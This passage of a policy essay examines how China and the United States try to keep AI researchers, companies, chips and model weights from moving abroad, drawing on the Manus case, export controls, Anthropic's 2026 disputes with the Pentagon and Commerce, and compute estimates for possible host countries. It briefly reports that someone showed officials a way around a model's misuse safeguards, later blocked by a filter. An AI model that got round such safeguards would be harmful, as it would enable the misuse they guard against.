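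The order probably did not recover everything. Manus's staff had worked inside Meta for about five months before Meta cut off their access to its data, and Meta would have kept anything they had taught their colleagues. But China prevented a permanent transfer of the team, which was worth more than that knowledge, and showed other founders that a completed sale could still be undone.

### The exit rules of September 15, 2026

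China published new border rules on July 31, about three months after it blocked the sale. They took effect on September 15. Much of the regulation concerns visa agents, false applications and travel warnings, but Article 4 lets the authorities stop a Chinese citizen from leaving on three grounds. Xinhua's *受权发布丨国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026) carries the official text:

| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
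| --- | --- | --- |
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or for crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | 6 months to 3 years after the penalty ends |
| Unlawful activity abroad that endangers national security or interests | A national government department, or the government of the person's home province | 6 months to 3 years after returning to China |
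| Breaking rules on export controls, technology imports and exports, or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another national department | None stated |

The third ground matters most for AI researchers, and it is the only one without a stated limit. The American order that kept Qian Xuesen in California also seems to have been open-ended.

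Under Article 6, the authorities must tell the person in writing why they cannot leave and how to challenge the decision. They can withhold this notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. A case about sensitive AI technology could easily fall under that exception, so AI researchers who are barred from leaving may not be told why or how to challenge the decision.

Lawyers and trade specialists disagree about the third ground. *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), an analysis by the Japanese export-control center CISTEC that mentions the Manus case, concludes that the article provides a clear legal basis for bans whenever somebody may threaten national security, even if they have not breached a specific law such as the export-control rules. Song and Guan, in an analysis for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, say that the person must have broken a relevant rule and that having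 a particular job or employer is not enough. The text supports Song and Guan, but the phrase "or similar matters" gives officials considerable room to decide which rules count, and the investment rules in the Manus case might well qualify.

The authorities could already stop people from leaving. Song and Guan trace this power to the exit and entry law, in force since 2013, and officials kept the Manus founders from leaving six months before the new rules began. The regulation mainly adds a published ground aimed at technology and a general duty to give written notice.

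Song and Guan advise companies to take particular care when a core team relocates, an employee joins a foreign competitor, or a sale moves technology abroad. Manus's move and sale involved at least two of these. Song and Guan also tell companies to check whether remote access or even a conversation could count as exporting controlled technology. Advice was hard to prosecute in the German centrifuge cases. An exit ban partly avoids this problem because, after one violation, the authorities can keep the adviser in the country without proving what he would have told people abroad.

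The exit ban on people who have acted against China's interests abroad starts only when they come home, so anyone who expects one has a good reason to stay away.

Some Chinese citizens worried that the rules would make ordinary travel harder. According to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration of China, which monitors online discussion, replied that the measures were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not at citizens with legitimate reasons to travel. This is consistent with Article 4, which requires some kind of violation. But it has little bearing on AI staff, because the reported limits on their travel do not depend on a violation.

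### Permission to travel, for staff and their families

In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that Chinese government agencies had begun requiring people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval for foreign trips. China had long placed such limits on executives of state-owned companies, researchers in sensitive fields and some leading academics. Those newly restricted included startup founders, researchers and executives, according to ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, but the people who described the policy did not say how many it covered.

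By late September, the spouses and children of some AI and chipmaking executives reportedly also needed permission to travel abroad, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流*, a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's report, adds that this was not a complete ban and that it was unclear whether it applied to the families of everyone under restriction. Officials planned to add more people over time.

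These accounts all rely on Bloomberg's anonymous sources, so repetition by other outlets adds little evidence. The details are plausible, and extending the restrictions to families would be effective because a researcher allowed to attend a conference is more likely to return if his wife and children cannot join him abroad.

The approvals seem to conflict with Song and Guan's reading of the border rules, under which officials cannot keep people in China just because of where they work. They probably rest on a separate arrangement between the agencies and the companies or individuals. A Chinese AI specialist on the list needs an official's approval to leave, whereas Chinese students in the United States in the 1950s could leave unless officials had issued an order against it.

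China has also tried to limit foreign investment that can draw companies abroad. In April it was considering requiring AI companies to get approval before seeking American investment, and it had reportedly warned Moonshot AI and ByteDance. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says the sale of Manus had increased officials' fears of losing technology and talent.

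These controls could lead some people to leave China earlier. A student or junior engineer can still leave without attracting much attention, but a successful founder may need permission for a family holiday. Gordon expects some founders to set up their companies abroad from the start. Bloomberg concluded that ambitious specialists might have to choose early in their careers whether to stay. If some left, China would keep more of its established experts but lose some of their potential successors.

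### Britain's offer to Anthropic

Britain made a more ordinary offer in 2026 to Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic had refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon named Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label threatened the company's business with defense contractors as well as with the Pentagon itself, and Anthropic went to court over it.

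In April the *Financial Times* reported that British officials had prepared proposals for Anthropic, ranging from a larger London office to a second stock market listing in London. Later that month Anthropic announced that it would take a London office with room for about 800 people, several times the number it employed there. A fast-growing company might have done this anyway, so this is weak evidence that the British proposals worked.

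Britain was asking Anthropic to expand, which did not amount to sheltering it. The Pentagon had restricted the company as a supplier, but nobody had ordered it to stop developing AI, and it kept its headquarters and main research operation in the United States. If the United States had ordered it to stop, Britain would have had to defy its closest ally to shelter it, and the United States might have used legal powers to block the company's departure.

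As with Qian, the United States may have made its own specialists easier to recruit by treating them as a threat. But leaving would have been harder for Anthropic than for Qian, who could book passage on a ship. The company would have had to move thousands of people and find somewhere else to run its models.

### Who has stayed and who has gone home

Available data suggest that Chinese researchers who establish themselves in the United States mostly stay. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still there in 2025. Relations between the two countries worsened over that period, so the figure is good evidence against a mass return.

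The sample is weaker evidence about younger people. Researchers who already had good jobs in 2019 had less reason to move than a student choosing a first job in 2025, and the sample does not measure how many talented students never went to the United States.

In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, traced the careers of more than 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had returned to China.

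The two results don't necessarily conflict, because each study started with a group that made its result more likely. Carnegie started with people who had jobs in America, and Hoover started with people who had written papers for a Chinese company. Neither study estimates how likely a Chinese student who goes to America is to return.

Hoover's result still shows that DeepSeek could build a leading AI team mostly from people who had trained at home, rather than from returnees like Qian. That makes exit controls more attractive to China, because many of its best researchers have never left and have no foreign post to return to. It also limits what the United States could gain by trying to keep Chinese graduates from going home, since more than half of DeepSeek's authors were never in the United States.

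## How far an AI team resembles a rocket team

China tries to keep its AI specialists by controlling who can cross the border. The United States might be able to keep an AI company without restricting anyone's travel, because the company would have to leave its computers behind. Anders Woodruff argues this in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

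Woodruff imagines a company that wants to escape the reach of the American government, perhaps because of new regulations or a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon. To become independent, it would have to take its chips, staff, money and model weights abroad. He thinks it would fail, for four reasons:

1. The government would notice. Hundreds or thousands of people would have to coordinate the move, and he compares the news to Lockheed Martin announcing that it was leaving for Canada.
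2. The president could block the chips, the money and the weights under existing law, without a vote in Congress.
3. The company could not stay competitive without them.
4. The government would use these powers, because both parties treat the American lead in AI as a matter of national security.

The first premise is hard to dispute for a whole company but much weaker for a small team. More than 60 missile engineers from Miass got as far as preparing to leave Russia, and Khan flew home from Amsterdam with his family. The other three premises need more explanation.

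### What the government could block

The main power over chips is export control. Under a 2018 law, the Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology and can require a license to export them. According to GAO, the auditing office of Congress, Commerce has sole responsibility for enforcing these rules. An export need not involve a sale, so a company that ships its own chips to its own building abroad is exporting them.

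The controls also cover chips that have never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, an advanced chip made in Taiwan can require an American license if its maker used American technology or software. Woodruff therefore thinks a company could not simply abandon its American computers and buy new ones. The government could threaten to cut off any manufacturer that supplied it.

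Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad can freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. A company that moved would need foreign banks, landlords and suppliers, so almost everything it did would qualify. The requirement that the threat come from abroad may be hard to meet, since the company would be American. Woodruff expects the government to argue that powerful AI outside American control is the threat. He also thinks a recent court ruling against President Trump's tariffs would not help the company, because a ban, unlike a tariff, is not a tax.

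Neither power lets the government stop people from leaving. Congress excluded ordinary travel transactions from the emergency powers act, so the president could use it to freeze a company's bank account but not to stop an engineer from buying a plane ticket.

The law on model weights is less settled than Woodruff suggests when he writes that moving a company's intellectual property would be illegal. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations on the export control list. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that the rule exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models weaker than the best open ones. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally deleted the entry for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim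 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). To stop a company from copying its weights to a foreign computer, the government would now probably need a new order, issued before the copy was made.

### The order of June 12, 2026

The government has shown that it can issue such an order quickly. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a powerful model with safeguards against misuse in hacking, and offered vetted organizations Mythos 5, a version with some of those safeguards removed. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, it received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign citizen, anywhere in the world, could use either model.

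The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export." Companies can trigger this rule unintentionally. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, warned that foreign staff could trigger it by using an internal tool that passes their requests to the model.

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for everybody the same day. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards, and it considered this bypass minor.

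The standoff lasted eighteen days. On June 26 Commerce exempted certain trusted organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had agreed to take steps against misuse and had trained a filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

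This is good evidence for Woodruff's fourth premise, and the provocation was much smaller than a company leaving the country. The government acted over one reported flaw, even though the order interrupted work at the National Security Agency, which was using Mythos. Officials had first tried to persuade Anthropic to hold the models back, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, and gave the order when that failed.

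But the legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown writes that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let it control such use. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Courts have voided this kind of improvised control before, as in Han-Lee Mao's case in 1953, but Mao had to wait for his ruling, and a company halfway through a move could not run for long without its models.

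The clause about foreign employees could also work against the government. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign researchers could not lawfully use the company's best models. If the restriction had lasted, some of them would have had a strong reason to look for work elsewhere, much as Qian did when he lost his clearance.

### The case of the missing chips

The American record on chip smuggling is the best argument against Woodruff. He writes that smugglers usually move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a leading company would need millions. But new allegations emerged in November 2026 that at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips had gone to China, according to *Nvidia faces deepening scrutiny over China chip ties, CEO affair* (2026). At $30,000 to $50,000 each, that would be 150,000 to 250,000 chips.

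Other Chinese companies may have used American chips without smuggling them. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, is suspected of selling them remote access to such chips. According to sources cited in CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months, but got little help* (2026), Singapore took the passport of an executive linked to the company for eight months and asked the United States for help with its investigation, but got little.

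If these reports are right, the United States can be quite relaxed about its own controls. Woodruff replies that chip exports make money for American companies and the government can stop them later, whereas a company that leaves takes its profits with it and is hard to bring back. This seems right, and the companies' reliance on rented chips also supports him. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic was using computing power equal to about 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips and OpenAI about 1.7 million. Both companies rent nearly all of it from cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon, so they could not ship the chips abroad even if exports went unchecked.

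The scandal also produced a stricter rule within days. BIS (2026), the export control office at Commerce, announced it on November 15 and noted that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work. The rule has two parts that matter here:

- Exporters need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center, in any country, will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," which works out to only about 760 H100s.
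- Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for a company with its headquarters in the United States.

A company that wants to leave seems unable to rely on the exception in the second part. An American company can expand in Singapore fairly freely, but it would lose that privilege if it moved its headquarters there.

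### Staff who leave without the company

Members of an AI team could move abroad without their company by resigning and joining a foreign firm. Some researchers already do this in small numbers, and former staff of Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French company Mistral.

Woodruff concedes that the government probably could not stop individuals from leaving with their own money, but argues that what they remember is "probably insufficient" to compete with the companies they left. He offers little evidence for this, and earlier cases are mixed. More than twenty British scientists came home from Los Alamos and still needed five years to build a bomb, but Gernot Zippe reproduced the Soviet centrifuge from memory in about two years. Whether memory is enough depends on what kind of knowledge AI researchers carry and what else they need to use it.

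| | Rockets | Centrifuges | AI models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is tacit | Getting a large missile through hundreds of failed tests | Making delicate parts and adjusting the machine | Knowing which training methods will work at large scale |
| What can be copied | Drawings, captured rockets | Drawings, lists of suppliers | Code and the finished weights |
| What must be bought | Engines, guidance, a test range | Machine tools, special metals, thousands of parts | Chips, buildings, electricity |
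| How soon results came, or could come | About 1 year to fly rebuilt V-2s, 8 for a new missile | About 2 years for Zippe, less than 3 for Iraq's test machines | Days with copied weights, months to a few years for a new model |

AI work depends partly on tacit knowledge. Training a large model costs too much for a company to try many versions at full size, so it has to guess from small experiments what will work in a big one. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas describes wanting to be sure that "you've algorithmically got the right thing" before paying for the large run. This takes judgment much like that of the bomb designers, who also could not test every change.

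xAI's Grok 4 may show what happens without it. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that it lacked improvements in method that other companies had made. If so, chips were not enough, and a recruit from one of those companies could have been worth a great deal.

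Still, an AI researcher's knowledge probably goes out of date and spreads faster than a weapons designer's. A new bomb designer needed five years to become useful, partly because tests were rare. AI researchers can run many small experiments in a week, and each one leaves code and records that a colleague can read. DeepSeek built a leading team mostly from people who had never worked or studied outside China. A defector could save a host country months of failed experiments, but probably not five years.

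AI differs most from the earlier technologies in how easily it can be copied. The Soviet Union did not perfect its copy of the V-2 until 1950, even with German engineers and actual missiles. Copied model weights work at once, and nobody has to understand them. An AI team that left with the weights would therefore be far more useful at first than one that left without them, whereas having its papers did not make von Braun's team far more useful at first.

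An AI team resembles a rocket team more closely in what its host must buy. Most hosts today would lack advanced chips, as Egypt lacked guidance systems. Chips are also very expensive in bulk. According to Epoch AI's figures, a data center in Indiana with about 700,000 H100-equivalents cost $35 billion, or about $50,000 per H100-equivalent.

### How long a host would need to train a model

The time a training run takes is the total number of operations divided by the number of chips and by the speed each chip reaches in practice. At the same speed per chip, halving the number of chips doubles the time.

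Suppose a training run takes 5×10^26 operations and each chip performs 4×10^14 per second. The run would take 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days, on 100,000 chips, and about four years on 10,000.

Both assumptions need updating. The first comes from Grok 4, a 2025 model whose training run is still the largest with a published estimate. Epoch finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, so another year of growth would put a leading run at around 2.5×10^27. Companies rarely publish the true figure anymore.

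The assumed chip speed was also somewhat low. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100 a rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, the less precise format that many developers now use. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, a reasonable guess, each chip performs about 8×10^14 operations per second, twice the original assumption.

The table applies these figures to real sites. Except for Horinger, the capacities come from Epoch AI's list of large data centers. Those marked with an asterisk were projections when Epoch published them.

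| Site | H100-equivalents | 5×10^26 operations | 2.5×10^27 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A small host with 10,000 chips | 10,000 | 2 years | 10 years |
| Huawei, Horinger (China) | about 77,000 | 95 days | 16 months |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei (China) | 130,000 | 56 days | 9 months |
| Stargate UAE, December 2026* | 250,000 | 29 days | 146 days |
| DayOne, Nusajaya (Malaysia), October 2026* | 490,000 | 15 days | 75 days |
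| Colossus 2 (Tennessee), July 2026* | 1.1 million | 7 days | 33 days |

The figure for Horinger follows from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which gives the site 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

A ten-year training run is useless, because anyone who started a few years later with better chips and methods would finish first. Epoch AI uses this reasoning to estimate the longest run worth starting, and suggests that runs might stop getting longer after about 2027. A host with 10,000 chips could employ a team but would need far more to keep it at the front of the field; 250,000 would be enough if the team could use all of them.

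Even that is too optimistic, because the final training run is only part of the work. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and development in 2025, and that most of its research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs. Half of OpenAI's total would be roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents, so the whole Emirati site would offer less than a third of what OpenAI's researchers had a year earlier.

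On the other hand, Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together held probably under half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, with OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 percent. These estimates imply a world total of about 12 to 17 million H100-equivalents. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71 percent, which leaves 3 to 5 million for everybody else. Some of the rest belongs to other American companies, but a determined government with tens of billions of dollars could probably assemble enough in a few years if the United States did not object.

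Woodruff expects the United States to keep most chips at home, and for now it has. But the site in the United Arab Emirates, which belongs to the Emirati company G42 and serves OpenAI, is due to grow to 2 million H100-equivalents by 2028. Once the chips are there, the United States could refuse to send more but would have trouble getting them back. The Emirates would be a much more capable host in 2028 than in 2026, although without new deliveries its chips would soon fall behind, since the largest site's capacity has been doubling every seven months.

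### Open models and AI researchers

Two recent changes make the comparison with rockets less reliable.

An AI team no longer has to start from nothing. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, and Nextgov noted in mid-2026 that Chinese open-weight models were beginning to show hacking skills similar to those of leading American models. Stolen weights are therefore worth less, because a copy of the best closed model would put a host only months ahead of where it could be for free. Von Braun's team would have been worth much less to the United States if nearly current rockets had been freely available.

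Companies keep some of their strongest models from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. A team that stole one of these would gain more than it could from a public model, but it could get most of the benefit without committing a crime.

Second, AI models now do a growing share of AI research. If this continues, a team that leaves without its company's weights will also lose much of its ability to do research. That would support Woodruff's reply to the objection about individual staff. But open models weaken the reply again, because if they stay only months behind, a sheltered team could download models almost as good as the ones it had lost.

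A host can download open models but not chips. Models that do research need chips to run on, and so do their experiments, so a host with few chips would have to choose between running more models and running more experiments. As models take over more of the research, staff should matter less and compute should matter more, while the team's weights should matter mainly if they are well ahead of the open models. But models have not replaced the staff yet, and a host would probably still want the people for the next year or two.

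### Which responses would work on AI staff

Exit bans suit China better than the United States. China can require listed people to ask permission before they travel. The American government would have to act against people one at a time. It can revoke a citizen's passport on national security grounds, as the Supreme Court held in *Haig v. Agee* (1981), a case about a former CIA officer. A foreign resident could ask for a hearing, as Mao did. Stopping either person would be slow and unpopular if they had done nothing illegal.

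The Soviet Union could hold the German engineers but could not make them inventive. That would not matter to a state that had banned AI work and only wanted to keep its specialists from doing it for somebody else. But a rocket engineer has to be near the test stand, while an AI researcher can log in to a foreign data center from home, so an exit ban would achieve little unless the state also monitored what he did online.

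Prosecution is best suited to stolen weights, because moving a large file off a company's computers can leave a trace. German prosecutors, by contrast, needed evidence from Iraq to prove what Schaab had sold. Woodruff adds that a very capable model would look suspicious if its owner had never done a large training run. Open models weaken this evidence, because the owner could say it had improved one of them.

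The larger difficulty is that penalties come too late. In the centrifuge cases somebody usually had a warning within a year, but most of the penalties came years later or not at all. Such delays were already a problem when a bomb program took a decade, and a host with enough chips could train a new model before prosecutors finished requesting extradition. The threat of punishment could still deter people from leaving, particularly those with families or property in their home country.

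Pressure on the host is the strongest American tool, because almost every possible host needs American chips. Israel had nothing comparable to withhold from Egypt, and West Germany was afraid to use the leverage it had. Woodruff expects the United States to press even its allies, and he points out that it has threatened them over chip exports to China and used sanctions to make European companies stop trading with Iran. If Britain sheltered an American team, for example, it would risk losing far more than one company's tax revenue is worth.

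This pressure would not work on China, which is already subject to the controls. China has fewer chips, but Alibaba's site at Zhangbei could have trained a model the size of Grok 4 in about two months. China also cannot apply the same pressure when its researchers leave for the United States, because it does not supply the chips. That may be why it has relied on exit bans and pressure within its reach, as it did with Manus.

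Paid work at home drew the German engineers back from Egypt and probably helped keep the Russians from leaving. Doing the same for AI researchers would cost far more. Anthropic's researchers reportedly earn about $350,000 to $800,000 a year, so the $25.5 million that the Moscow science center awarded to more than 11,000 scientists in 2010 would pay about 32 researchers for a year at the top of that range. A few people earn far more. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

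A government could still afford the salaries. A team of 200, about as many as the Hoover study found among DeepSeek's authors, would cost $160 million a year at $800,000 each. OpenAI has committed to spending around $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than 300 times as much. Matching the salaries might not be enough, because many AI researchers also own shares in their company, and an order to stop its main work could destroy most of the shares' value on the same day. The government would have to replace some of that lost value or expect people to look for another employer who would.

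The home government would also have to find returning researchers worthwhile work. The rocket engineers who came back from Cairo got jobs building rockets for a European satellite launcher instead of for Nasser. An AI researcher whose government had banned the training of larger models would need permitted work of similar interest, such as making existing models safer or applying them to medicine, and enough chips to do it properly. After a ban, many of the chips that the larger models would have used would be idle, so this work might be the easiest part of the offer to fund.
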